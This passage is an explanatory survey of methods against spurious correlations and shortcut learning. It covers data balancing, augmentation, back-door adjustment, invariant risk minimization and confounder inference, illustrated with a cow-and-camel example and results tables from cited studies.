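For a test on a physical robot arm, Xing and colleagues recorded 20 demonstrations of putting a tissue bag on a plate, all from the left camera, and 20 of doing the same with a snack bag, all from the right. Both bags were on the table every time. They trained π0 further on these demonstrations, then swapped the cameras.

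People watched videos of the trials and scored how much the robot followed the shortcut, from 0 (it attempted the requested task) to 1 (it clearly attempted the task associated with the camera).

| Training data | Shortcut score | Success rate with cameras swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| With a third object, seen from both cameras | 0 | 0.75 |
| With artificial views from the other camera | 0.15 | 0.55 |

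The demonstrations with the third object "bridge" the two sub-datasets by giving them a shared task, which weakens the arrow from sub-dataset to task. But each bag still appears from only one camera, so a policy could fit all the training data by following the instruction for the third object and the camera for the bags. The result therefore depends on how π0 generalizes, and the formula does not guarantee it.

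The researchers ran ten trials per condition. If both swapped combinations count as conditions, success rose from 4 of 20 trials to 15 of 20, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference between 0.75 and 0.55 could easily be due to chance. The bridge also gave the policy extra training data, and no condition added the same amount of data from the original combinations for comparison.

### Balancing by weight

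When collectors can't go back for more pictures, developers can give each existing example a weight:

w(y, c) = P(y) P(c) / P(y, c)

The numerator is how often label y and place c would occur together if they were independent, and the denominator is how often they actually do. A combination gets a weight below 1 if it is more common than it would be under independence, and above 1 if it is rarer. For cows in the pasture country, the weight is 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.45 = 0.56.

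| | Pictures | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cows, pasture country | 900 | 0.56 | 500 |
| Camels, pasture country | 100 | 5 | 500 |
| Cows, dry country | 100 | 5 | 500 |
| Camels, dry country | 900 | 0.56 | 500 |

The 855 cows on green ground in the pasture country now count as 475, and the five in the dry country count as 25, for a total of 500. The other three combinations of animal and ground also come to 500 each, so the correlation falls from 0.72 to 0. Weighting imitates removing the arrow from place to label, although the place still influenced which animals the photographers found.

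Weighting reduces the effective number of examples, because 200 of the 2,000 pictures now carry half the weight. A standard measure of that number, (Σw)² / Σw², gives 720 here. Discarding pictures until each country had 100 of each animal would leave only 400. Even so, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, cite work suggesting that discarding makes models more robust than weighting does. One possible reason is that a large network can fit every training example perfectly, after which the weights hardly matter.

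Puli and colleagues also balance data without a record of the place. They train a model to predict the label from a part of the image that should contain no core features, such as the border of a chest X-ray. They then weight each example by P(y) / P(y | border), the same formula with the border in place of c.

This weighting fails if the model memorizes its training examples. The model then gives every correct label a probability of 1, so all examples of a class get the same weight and place still predicts the label. To avoid this, the researchers split the data into five parts and calculate the weights for each part with a model trained on the other four.

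### Why a balanced dataset can still teach a model to use the place

Balancing removes the link between label and style, so a feature that depends only on style no longer helps predict the label. But some features depend on both, such as a faint haze on an X-ray that could come from pneumonia or an old scanner. Puli and colleagues show that a model trained on balanced data can rely on such mixed features and then fail elsewhere.

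Suppose cows are darker than camels, and green ground is darker than beige. The share of pictures that look dark overall might be:

| | Green ground | Beige ground |
|---|---|---|
| Cow | 90% | 40% |
| Camel | 60% | 10% |

In the balanced data, each animal is on green ground half the time, so 65% of the cow pictures and 35% of the camel pictures are dark. A model that labels dark pictures "cow" and the rest "camel" is right 65% of the time. In a place where 90% of the cows stand on beige ground and 90% of the camels on green, only 45% of the cow pictures are dark, compared with 55% of the camel pictures. The model is then right 45% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

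Puli and colleagues propose a test for such features. In the balanced data, once the feature is known, the style should give no further information about the label. Overall darkness fails this test, because a dark picture shows a cow 60% of the time if the ground is green and 80% if it is beige. The animal's shape would pass if the ground did not affect how the shape looks.

A model that uses only features that pass the test provably does at least as well as one that ignores the image, however the link between label and style changes. The proof assumes that a given label and style produce the same kinds of images everywhere. It also assumes that each class makes up the same share of images in every place, though developers can correct for known differences in these shares.

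Their method, NuRD, combines the weights with a training penalty on features that fail the test. They tried it on the Waterbirds pictures and on chest X-rays from two collections, MIMIC and CheXpert. In training, 90% of the pneumonia images came from MIMIC and 90% of the healthy ones from CheXpert. The test set reversed these proportions, and the Waterbirds test set did the same with backgrounds.

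| Dataset and method | Accuracy, training mix | Accuracy, link reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, ordinary training | 91% | 66% |
| Birds, NuRD | 85% | 83% |
| X-rays, ordinary training | 89% | 37% |
| X-rays, NuRD | 75% | 61% |

A bird model reached 90% when trained on pictures where background and bird were unrelated from the start, so NuRD recovered most of the loss. The gain on X-rays was large, but Puli and colleagues, who had shrunk the images to 32 by 32 pixels, consider the accuracy too low for clinical use. Since NuRD uses both the weights and the penalty, these figures don't show how much balancing alone would achieve.

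Cutting off the border did not help. Ordinary training on the central part of the image gave 65% accuracy for the birds and 39% for the X-rays, because the center also contains traces of the background or the hospital. NuRD instead uses the border to learn which label those traces suggest.

### Altering images to imitate an intervention

Data augmentation means altering training images at random while keeping their labels. In the graph by Ilse and colleagues, the landscape influences style features such as color. If developers recolor each picture at random, its color no longer depends on the landscape, which simulates removing the arrow from landscape to color. Place and label remain correlated, but that correlation no longer makes color predict the label.

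This works only if altering the finished image has the same effect as altering the style before the camera took the picture. If f stands for the process that turns style and core features into an image, the condition is

alter(f(style, core)) = f(changed style, core)

Rotating a photograph imitates a change in camera angle reasonably well. Shifting all the colors in a photograph of a cow does not imitate moving the cow to a desert, because the cow changes color along with the grass. The color shift can still help if coat color is not needed to recognize the animal.

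Ilse and colleagues recommend changing a feature at random rather than setting it to one fixed value, because a random change doesn't require knowing the original value. They cite a comparison on tissue slides from nine laboratories, in which random color changes worked better than stain normalization. To normalize a slide, software first has to estimate its original colors, and it can get them wrong.

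To choose among ten alterations, such as rotation or a change of brightness, Ilse and colleagues train a classifier for each one to identify the place from the altered images. They keep the alteration that makes the place hardest to identify, along with any others that do about equally well. The method needs a record of where each training image was taken, but no images from the new place.

The method was tested on three datasets. In Rotated MNIST, the "place" is the angle of a handwritten digit. In Colored MNIST, the link between color and label reverses in the test data. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object, and each style serves in turn as the new place. The table shows accuracy in the new place.

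| Dataset | Ordinary training | Selected alterations | All ten alterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 85.7% | 95.9% | 70.5% |
| Colored MNIST | 17.1% | 74.1% | 65.4% |
| PACS | 67.1% | 74.9% | 58.8% |

The selected alterations helped on all three datasets. On Colored MNIST, they brought accuracy close to 75%, which is the maximum because the dataset's makers flipped a quarter of the labels at random. On PACS, most of the benefit came from sketches, where accuracy rose from 54.1% to 72.2%, while on photographs it rose by less than a percentage point.

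The evidence for the selection procedure is weaker. It clearly worked on Rotated MNIST, where the classifier predicted the angle with 65% accuracy under random rotation and at least 89% under any other alteration. On Colored MNIST, the classifier's accuracy was about 50% with every alteration, the same as guessing between the two training environments. The procedure chose changes of hue and position based on differences in accuracy of a few thousandths of a percentage point.

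On PACS, the classifier identified the place correctly between 96% and 97% of the time, whatever the alteration. The selected color changes still made the model more accurate in new places. An alteration evidently doesn't need to hide the place completely if it disrupts the features that the model would otherwise use.

### When an alteration damages core features

Using all ten alterations at once gave worse results than ordinary training on Rotated MNIST and PACS. Ilse and colleagues think some combinations destroy core features. Random rotation alone caused a large drop on PACS, probably because animals and people are usually upright and the model had used this to recognize them. An alteration can therefore remove useful information even when the label stays correct, as when a horse is turned upside down. Rotation helped on the MNIST digits, but it can make a 6 look like a 9.

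Changing the data may be worthwhile even if it damages some core features. Ilse and colleagues simulated data with five style features and five core features, and added random noise to different numbers of each. When they added noise to all five style features and no core features, the error was the same as for a model that had only the core features. Adding noise to core features increased the error, but when at least three style features also received noise, the error in the new setting was still lower than with ordinary training.

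The cow and camel example shows the same trade-off. Suppose random recoloring forced a model to use shape but also blurred the outlines, so that shape identified the animal correctly only 70% of the time instead of 80%. The model would beat the color rule's 50% in a place where the background is unrelated to the animal, but it would do worse than that rule in the places where the training images were taken.

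More elaborate alterations can target a particular feature. For the robot arm, Xing and colleagues used an image generator to show each demonstration from the other camera, which raised the success rate from 0.2 to 0.55. In another experiment, one sub-dataset contained only a banana and the other only a watermelon, each with its own camera and background. The researchers cut the objects out of the images, filled in the background and swapped the objects between the two sub-datasets. The shortcut score fell from 0.8 to 0.25 on the real arm and from 1.0 to 0.68 in a simulator. These alterations depend on software that can separate an object from its surroundings, and the researchers have not tried them on a dataset as large as Open X-Embodiment.

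### Costs and required information

| Change to the data | Arrow it cuts | Information needed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting each class equally in each place | place to label | which places and classes to cover | finding rare combinations |
| Assigning backgrounds and viewpoints at random | place to style | which style features to control | new images, many of them unusable |
| Balancing | place to label, in the weighted data only | the place of each example, or a stand-in such as the border | fewer effective examples |
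| Augmentation | place to style, for the altered features only | which features are style and how to change them | possible damage to core features |

Balancing is the easiest change when the files record the place and every label occurs in every place. Augmentation doesn't need that record if developers know which features to alter. It suits a known trace, such as the color of a stain, better than the many faint traces that identify a hospital. A small square from the center of an X-ray was enough to identify its source, so developers would have to alter almost the whole image to hide the source.

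Balancing is impossible when label and place coincide completely, as in the COVID-19 dataset built from two sources, because the missing combinations have no examples to weight. Developers then need new images. The bridge experiment suggests that these might not have to cover every label, but it involved a single robot arm and three objects.

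## Training methods that discount or use the place

Balancing and augmentation change the training examples. Developers can instead change the training objective so that a model gains less from using the place. Their options depend on whether the dataset records the place itself, several pictures of the same object, the style feature, or another variable that hints at the place. Some researchers argue that a model should use the place instead of ignoring it, and have developed ways to infer it when the dataset doesn't record it.

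### Averaging over recorded places

A model trained on pooled pictures in effect guesses where each one was taken. If x is a picture, the probability it learns for label y is

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, c) P(c | x)

where the sum runs over the places c. The camel-like shape on green ground has an 87% chance of coming from the pasture country. The pooled answer of 0.61 is therefore a weighted average of the chances of a cow in the pasture country and the dry one, 0.87 × 0.69 + 0.13 × 0.03.

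Back-door adjustment, a formula from causal inference, replaces this guess with each place's fixed share of the training data:

Σ P(y | x, c) P(c)

The answer becomes 0.5 × 0.69 + 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.36, so the model now labels the animal a camel. The same animal on beige ground would also get 0.36, because the ground gives no information about the animal within either country.

*Robust Text Classification in the Presence of Confounding Bias* (Landeiro and Culotta, 2016) applies the formula to text classifiers. The confounder is added to the classifier's inputs during training. For a new text, the classifier runs once for each possible value of the confounder and the results are averaged, so the true value isn't needed. Because the extra input accounts for the part of the label that the confounder explains, the classifier gives less weight to words that merely indicate the confounder. In one setting,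 accuracy rose from 60% to 81%.

The method depends on accurate records. Landeiro and Culotta (2017), in *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints*, predicted where Twitter users lived from their tweets. Gender, the confounder, was strongly correlated with location in the training data but weakly in the test data. Adjusting for gender raised the F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, from 0.79 to 0.85. When the researchers added errors to the recorded genders, the benefit shrank quickly.

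Like an imperfect proxy, inaccurate records leave part of the correlation in place. If the error rate is known, developers can estimate the true correlation r between confounder and label from the observed one r′:

r = r′ × √(1 + V_error / V_confounder)

The two V terms are the variances of the errors and of the true confounder. Landeiro and Culotta estimate the confounder's variance by subtracting the variance of the errors from the variance of the guesses. If guesses of the country are wrong 10% of the time, the guessed country correlates 0.64 with the animal. The variances are 0.09 and 0.16, so the formula multiplies 0.64 by 1.25 and recovers the true correlation of 0.80. Landeiro and Culotta then change individual guesses until the correlation matches the estimate. In some settings this worked about as well as having the true values.

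*Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (2023) applies the same adjustment to clinical notes from two institutions. The confounder is the source of each note, which developers usually know. Landeiro and Culotta (2018), in *Robust Text Classification Under Confounding Shift*, stress that developers should adjust only for actual confounders.

Averaging has two limits. In the cow example, the adjusted probability of 0.36 leads to the right decision, but it is too high for a new country with equal numbers of cows and camels, where only 20% of camel-like shapes are cows. Pearl's formula is meant for inputs that influence the label, whereas in a photograph the animal influences the pixels. Averaging also requires examples of each label in each place. In the COVID-19 dataset where the source determined the label, P(y | x, c) would be 0 or 1 for every image,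 whatever the lungs looked like.

### Invariant risk minimization

Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, also uses a record of where the examples came from. It looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in every environment. The model has two parts: Φ extracts features from the input, and w turns them into an answer. If R_e is the average loss in environment e, the objective is

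minimize Σ R_e(w∘Φ), where w must also be the best possible choice for Φ in each environment separately

This is too hard to solve directly, so in practice developers use a penalty:

minimize Σ [R_e(Φ) + λ × (slope of R_e(w·Φ) at w = 1)²]

The number w multiplies the model's outputs. If a slightly larger or smaller w would reduce the loss in some environment, the model is under- or overconfident there, and the penalty is positive. λ is the weight of the penalty in the training objective.

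In Colored MNIST, color agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, so a model that relies on color would learn the average, 85%. The log-odds for 85% are 1.73, so the slopes are 1.73 × (0.85 − 0.80) = 0.087 and 1.73 × (0.85 − 0.90) = −0.087. The penalty is the sum of their squares, 0.015. Shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in both environments, so a model that relies on shape has no penalty. Its loss is higher, at 0.56 per environment compared with 0.42, but its total is lower once λ exceeds about 19.

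IRM would not work if developers used the pasture country and the dry country as its two environments. The same camel-like shape usually means a cow in one and a camel in the other, so the relation between shape and label isn't invariant either. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, by Grunenwald and colleagues, explains that when the label produces the input, the best prediction depends on how common each class is, so IRM requires the same class proportions in every environment. If developers equalized the numbers of cows and camels in each country, the ground would no longer predict the animal, and ordinary training would be enough. IRM can improve on ordinary training when style and label are still linked within each environment and the strength of that link varies between environments.

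### Where IRM helps and where it does not

Grunenwald and colleagues' text experiments, with three tasks and three mechanisms behind the shortcut, met these favorable conditions. Both IRM and ordinary training adjusted only a simple classifier on top of DistilBERT, a small language model whose parameters stayed fixed. These are the accuracies for the common-cause version:

| Task | ERM, training mix | IRM, training mix | ERM, shortcut reversed | IRM, shortcut reversed |
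|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether readers found a book review helpful | 86.9% | 83.3% | 50.1% | 63.8% |
| Topic of a news article | 86.2% | 74.5% | 24.4% | 69.9% |
| Genre of a film | 74.0% | 71.8% | 62.2% | 69.1% |

Across all nine combinations of task and mechanism, IRM raised accuracy by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points when the shortcut reversed, and lowered it by 2.2 to 11.7 points when it did not. The largest gain was on the film texts with a label-generated shortcut, where accuracy rose from 14.7% to 72.8%.

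In the common-cause experiments, only the link between the hidden cause and the style varied. If the hidden cause were the country where a photo was taken, this would mean that each country's appearance changed but its animals stayed the same. Grunenwald and colleagues note that IRM fails if the hidden cause's influence on the label varies instead. If the mix of places varies, the best predictor can change even though every causal influence stays the same. Whether IRM succeeds then depends on what other stable information the text contains. The mix usually varies when developers pool data from several hospitals or countries.

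The paper also contains a result that conflicts with its main finding. In a search for the best λ, ordinary training was more accurate than every version of IRM on all three common-cause tasks, at every level of label noise, yet the text states that IRM always did better. The search may have used a different test set for these tasks, but the paper does not explain the difference. The evidence for the other two mechanisms is more consistent.

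Grunenwald and colleagues also ran tests with shortcuts that occur naturally in text. They trained classifiers to read short biographies and distinguish between two professions, such as physicians and nurses. In one training environment 99% of the people had the gender typical of their profession, and in the other 80% did. When they reversed the link between gender and profession, average accuracy over ten pairs was 43% with ordinary training and 79% with IRM. IRM's advantage was larger for similar professions, where the text gives fewer other clues. But for attorneys and paralegals, IRM reached only 47%, still below chance.

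IRM helped less when the misleading words carried some meaning of their own. The researchers inserted the name Morgan Freeman mostly into positive film reviews and Adam Sandler mostly into negative ones. With λ = 100, accuracy on reviews with a misleading name rose from 57.4% to 67.1%, but accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 75.9% to 71.6%. With λ = 10, overall accuracy in the new setting was 74.5%, only slightly above the 73.9% from ordinary training.

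On broader benchmarks, IRM has not had a clear advantage. Grunenwald and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz that questioned whether IRM beats ordinary training. They also cite WILDS, a benchmark of naturally occurring changes in data, on which IRM showed no consistent benefit. In a third study they cite, which helps explain the difference, IRM did little for sentence-pair classification when the environments were genres of text, but did better when the researchers chose environments in which a known shortcut varied in strength. Genres or hospitals may differ in many ways without the shortcut varying enough for IRM to help.

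Large networks can also keep the penalty small without learning anything invariant. If a network memorizes its training examples and gives each correct label a probability near 1, the loss and its slope are close to zero in every environment, even if the network relies on the background. Training only a small classifier largely avoided this problem in the text experiments.

### Comparing several pictures of the same object

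Developers may not know where any picture was taken but still know that two of them show the same person or animal. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen's method uses this information. A model that relies on core features should give nearly the same answer for both pictures, so they penalize the difference:

minimize average loss + λ × average of Var(f(x) | label, identity)

Here f(x) is the model's output before it becomes a probability. If the outputs for two pictures of the same cow are 3 and 1, their mean is 2 and their variance is 1. The penalty does not apply to differences between different cows. Pictures without a known partner contribute only to the average loss.

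Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen prove two theorems about this penalty. The first concerns very large changes in style, and it assumes that the model is a logistic regression and that style has a linear effect on the image:

image = k(core features) + W × style

Two pictures of the same object then differ only by W times the difference in their styles. A very large λ forces the model to give both the same output, so the output can't depend on that direction of change. With enough pairs to cover every direction in which style can vary, the output can't depend on style at all. As the dataset grows, the model's worst-case loss approaches the lowest that any such model could have. Ordinary training almost certainly leaves some weight on style, so a large enough change in style can make the resulting model's loss arbitrarily high.

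The proof assumes that style varies in all directions among pictures of the same object, that each style feature affects the image differently, and that there are at least as many repeated pictures as style features. If every repeated picture of an animal came from the same fixed camera, the background would not vary within any group, so the penalty would not discourage the model from using it.

The second theorem covers small changes and a wider range of models. If style can shift by a squared distance of up to ξ, measured relative to how much it normally varies within a group, then

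worst-case loss ≈ training loss + √ξ × average standard deviation of the loss within groups

This is because a small shift changes the loss roughly in proportion to its size. The most harmful shift moves style in the direction that affects the loss most, and the loss's variation within groups measures that sensitivity. Developers who expect shifts of up to a given size should therefore set λ to √ξ and penalize the standard deviation of the loss. The theorem assumes that the loss changes smoothly with style and that style varies little within groups. It also assumes unlimited data, so the formula is only a guide for a real dataset.

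In the experiment on detecting glasses, photographs with glasses had lower image quality. The researchers grouped pictures of the same person wearing glasses, and about a quarter of the 20,000 training images counted as repeats. The table shows error rates for this and three similar experiments.

| Task | Misleading style | Ordinary training, same link | Ordinary training, link reversed | Penalty, same link | Penalty, link reversed |
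|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses or none | image quality | 2% | 65% | 13% | 28% |
| Man or woman | glasses | 2% | 39% | 6% | 24% |
| Adult or child (stick figures) | movement | 3% | 41% | 4% | 9% |
| Horse or elephant | color | 24% | 52% | 30% | 30% |

The stick-figure experiment is the closest to the problem of place. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen suppose that the place of observation influences both age and movement, because photographs of children might mostly show them playing. Just 50 pairs cut the error from 41% to 9%. However, height reliably identifies age in these drawings, which is rarely true in real photographs.

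The penalty works best when the paired images differ only in the misleading feature. When the researchers instead paired each photograph of glasses with a copy of itself at a different image quality, the error after reversal fell from 28% to 13%. Adding the same copies to ordinary training did not help, because pictures with glasses still had lower quality. For the elephants, they added gray copies of 250 photographs. The penalty then made the error almost independent of color, which settles their question about gray elephants in favor of shape. However, the error on ordinary pictures rose by six percentage points.

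Grouping all pictures with the same label, without using identity, did not reduce the error after reversal in the man-or-woman task. Pictures of different men vary in core features as well as style, so a penalty on all differences between them discourages the model from using either.

### Choosing the right independence condition

If the dataset records the style feature, developers can penalize any relation between style and the model's answers. Veitch and colleagues compare two such penalties. For the cows and camels, they are

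marginal penalty = D(answers on green, answers on beige)

conditional penalty = D(answers for cows on green, cows on beige) + D(answers for camels on green, camels on beige)

D is a distance between distributions that is zero only when they are identical. The right penalty depends on the causal structure. In photographs, the animal produces the image, so the conditional penalty is appropriate.

The marginal penalty would greatly reduce accuracy here. In the pooled data, 86% of the pictures with green ground and 14% of those with beige ground show cows. A model whose predictions were independent of the ground would have to label the same share of each group "cow". If that share were half, the model could label at most 64% of the pictures correctly, even if it could recognize every animal.

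Veitch and colleagues tested this on reviews of clothing, shoes and jewelry. They altered common words such as "the" in a way that correlated with the review's score, then switched the alterations to see whether the model's predictions changed. With the conditional penalty, 1.4% of predictions changed, compared with 2.8% at best with the marginal penalty. A strong marginal penalty also reduced accuracy.

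They also trained models to predict from a review whether the product was labeled as clothing, and swapped positive adjectives in the reviews for negative ones. The marginal penalty made these models more sensitive to the swap than ordinary training did. When the label came from readers' votes on a review's helpfulness, the text influenced the label, and only the marginal penalty helped. As with IRM, the appropriate penalty improved accuracy when the link reversed and reduced it somewhat on the training mix.

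A model can satisfy the right condition and still depend on style. The penalties compare groups of answers, so a model could change its answer for many individual pictures when the ground changes, as long as the changes cancel out within each group. Veitch and colleagues describe this as an unavoidable limit of data in which each example appears in only one version.

A model that ignores style also cannot use features that depend on both style and label, even if they would improve its predictions everywhere. Veitch and colleagues leave the developer to decide whether that is desirable.

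### The case for using the place

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, argue that discounting the place is often the wrong goal. If a hidden cause influences both inputs and label, a change in its distribution between environments may also change the relation between inputs and label. A single rule for all environments would have to ignore useful information. They recommend learning relationships specific to each environment and adding proxies for the hidden cause.

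In a simulation by Reddy and colleagues, the outcome rose with the input within each environment, but the hidden cause made the pooled data slope downward. A model trained on the pooled data learned the downward slope, and models trained with IRM and two related methods behaved similarly. When they also gave the model summaries of each environment, such as the average and spread of the input, it learned the correct direction. Adding a proxy for the hidden cause improved its predictions further.

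Their evidence from real data comes from tables on subjects such as hospital readmission, income and food stamps. The table shows average accuracies.

| Method | What it minimizes | Familiar environments | New environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | average loss | 85.2% | 77.0% |
| Simple neural network | average loss | 83.6% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | loss in the worst environment | 78.4% | 72.3% |
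| IRM | average loss plus the invariance penalty | 71.2% | 64.9% |
| VREx | average loss plus differences in loss between environments | 59.7% | 63.1% |

IRM did worse than both versions of ordinary training, but most of the gap was already present in familiar environments. Its accuracy fell by 6.3 percentage points in new environments, compared with 8.2 for XGBoost. The main figures are also averages over five randomly chosen hyperparameter settings, which puts methods that need a carefully chosen penalty weight at a disadvantage.

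Extra inputs improved predictions even when they did not cause the outcome. In new environments, XGBoost was right 69.9% of the time with only the inputs that earlier researchers had conservatively classified as causes, and 77.0% of the time with all inputs. Most of that gain, though, came from inputs that were arguably causes too.

Reddy and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument. They measure predictive information, the number of bits that a model's answer Ŷ gives about the label Y, and derive

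I(Y;Ŷ) = I(Φ;Y | E) − I(Φ;Y | Ŷ)

where Φ stands for the model's features and E for the environment. The first term on the right is the information the features give within environments, and the second is information that the final answer fails to use. If the formula were correct, maximizing information within each environment would be the way to improve predictions.

The formula fails for the cows and camels. For a model that makes full use of shape and ground, the second term is zero, so the other two terms should be equal. But shape and ground together provide 0.55 bits of information about the animal in the pooled data and only about 0.1 bits once the country is known. The derivation assumes that opening a path in a causal graph always strengthens the dependence between the variables at its ends, but a graph shows only which dependences are possible, not how strong they are.

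Their measurements of hidden confounding are also doubtful. They estimate how much information the environment adds about the label once the inputs are known, and get about 2 in seven of eight datasets. A yes-or-no label contains at most 1 bit, so these values cannot be right. The simulation and the accuracy comparisons support their advice better, because they do not depend on the formula or on these estimates. But in most of the tabular datasets the inputs influence the label, whereas in photographs the label influences the input.

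Bellot and van der Schaar (2022), in *Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization*, take a position between the two camps. They show that a causal model does best after large changes to the observed inputs, while ordinary training adapts better when the hidden cause changes. Their objective allows a compromise:

minimize average loss + λ × variance across environments of the slope of the loss

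With λ = 0, this is ordinary training. IRM pushes the slope in each environment toward zero, but this objective only requires the slopes to be equal. When a hidden cause affects both the inputs and the part of the label the model can't explain, the true causal model has a nonzero slope. That slope is the same in every environment if the hidden cause's effect is.

In a simulation, the true effects of two inputs on the outcome were 0 and 1. Ordinary training estimated them as 0.91 and −1.02, and IRM as 0.75 and −0.76, so both got the sign of the second effect wrong. Requiring equal slopes gave 0.01 and 0.95. This result depends on the effects being additive. It also concerns finding true causes, and Bellot and van der Schaar acknowledge that this is not always the same as making the best predictions.

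### Inferring a hidden place

To learn a separate relationship for each place, a model has to know or infer the place. In *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders*, Prashant, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) infer a hidden cause from one additional variable, which can be a proxy for that cause or a record of which of several sources each example came from. In the second case, only one source needs labels.

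The method first trains a network to predict the proxy from the input, but forces the prediction to pass through a small number of hidden categories:

P(S | x) = Σ P(S | c) P(c | x)

The categories c then represent the possible values of the hidden cause. For each category, a separate part of the model, called an expert, learns to predict the label. The model then averages the experts' predictions, weighted by P(c | x). Ordinary training does the same implicitly, but making the categories explicit lets developers update the weights when the mix of places changes. They estimate the new mix from unlabeled examples, multiply each P(c | x) by the new share of c divided by its old share, and rescale the results to add up to 1.

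Suppose 90% of the new pictures come from the dry country, compared with 50% in training. The probability that the picture of the camel-like shape on green ground came from the pasture country falls from 0.87 to 0.43. The probability that it shows a cow falls from 0.61 to 0.31, so the model changes its answer to "camel". It still uses the ground as a clue, but adjusts for how rare pictures from the pasture country now are.

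Prashant and colleagues prove that the categories can be recovered, up to their names, under three assumptions. The proxy and the input must be independent once the hidden cause is known. Each value of the hidden cause must affect the proxy in its own way. And for each value there must be some inputs that identify it with a probability of at least η, which is more than one half. The error is at most proportional to

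(1 − η) / (2η − 1)

This is 0.01 for η = 0.99, 0.125 for η = 0.9 and 2 for η = 0.6, where the guarantee is useless. Detailed images often reveal their origin, so a high η is plausible. The independence assumption is harder to meet. For example, a scanner's model number would be a poor proxy for the hospital, because the scanner also leaves its own traces in the image.

The researchers tested the method on US census data, with state of residence as the hidden cause in three of the five tasks. They changed the mix of states between the training and test data.

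| Prediction | ERM | IRM | Inferred hidden cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 80.5% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| Same address as a year ago | 75.5% | 75.1% | 75.8% |
| Commute longer than 20 minutes | 55.2% | 56.2% | 65.8% |

IRM's results stayed close to those of ordinary training, even though it had access to the true state during training. The new method clearly helped with income and commuting, but the difference for addresses is too small to mean much. The researchers generated the commuting proxy artificially, so a real proxy might be less informative. None of the tests used images.

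The method also requires that new data contain only kinds of places that were in the training data. The semi-arid ranching country does not meet this condition because it has the animals of one training place and the ground of the other, a combination that no mixture of the two produces. A model that inferred the place from the ground would classify the ranching country as the dry country and predict camels.

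### When the place is legitimate evidence

The two camps are partly answering different questions. The chance that the camel-like shape on green ground is a cow depends on what is known about the place where the model is used:

| What is known | Chance of a cow |
|---|---|
| Pasture country | 0.69 |
| Dry country | 0.03 |
| Either country, in the same mix as the training data | 0.61 |
| Either country, with 90% of the pictures from the dry one | 0.31 |
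| A new country with equal numbers of both animals, where ground and animal are unrelated | 0.20 |

Each answer is correct in its own situation. Ordinary training always gives 0.61, and the mistake lies in using that number everywhere.

Species ranges are a good example of legitimate evidence. Zebras will probably still live in Kenya years from now, and the operator of a wildlife camera knows where it is. A model therefore doesn't need to infer the location from soil color, which might mislead it about a new camera.

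If the location is known, developers can train an image model that ignores the place and then combine its evidence with local records:

odds of a cow = local odds × evidence from the shape

In the pasture country, this gives odds of 9 × 1/4 = 2.25, or a probability of 0.69. If camels later became more common there, developers could change the 9 without retraining the image model. They couldn't adjust the link this way if it were part of a network's learned response to green pixels. The calculation works only if the animals look the same in both countries and the image model's probabilities are accurate.

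Even a reliable link can be unhelpful for some purposes. With shapes this unclear, the most accurate rule for someone who knows which country an image comes from is to label every animal in the pasture country a cow and every animal in the dry country a camel. This is right 90% of the time, compared with 80% for shape alone, but it never finds a camel in the pasture country. A farmer counting livestock might accept that, but an ecologist looking for animals outside their usual range could not, because the rule misses those animals. A doctor looking for a disease that is rare in the local hospital would have the same problem.

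A model should also ignore the place when its link to the label exists only in the dataset, as in the COVID-19 collections. The archive an image came from does not indicate how common the disease is at any hospital, so it is not a useful clue for diagnosing patients there.
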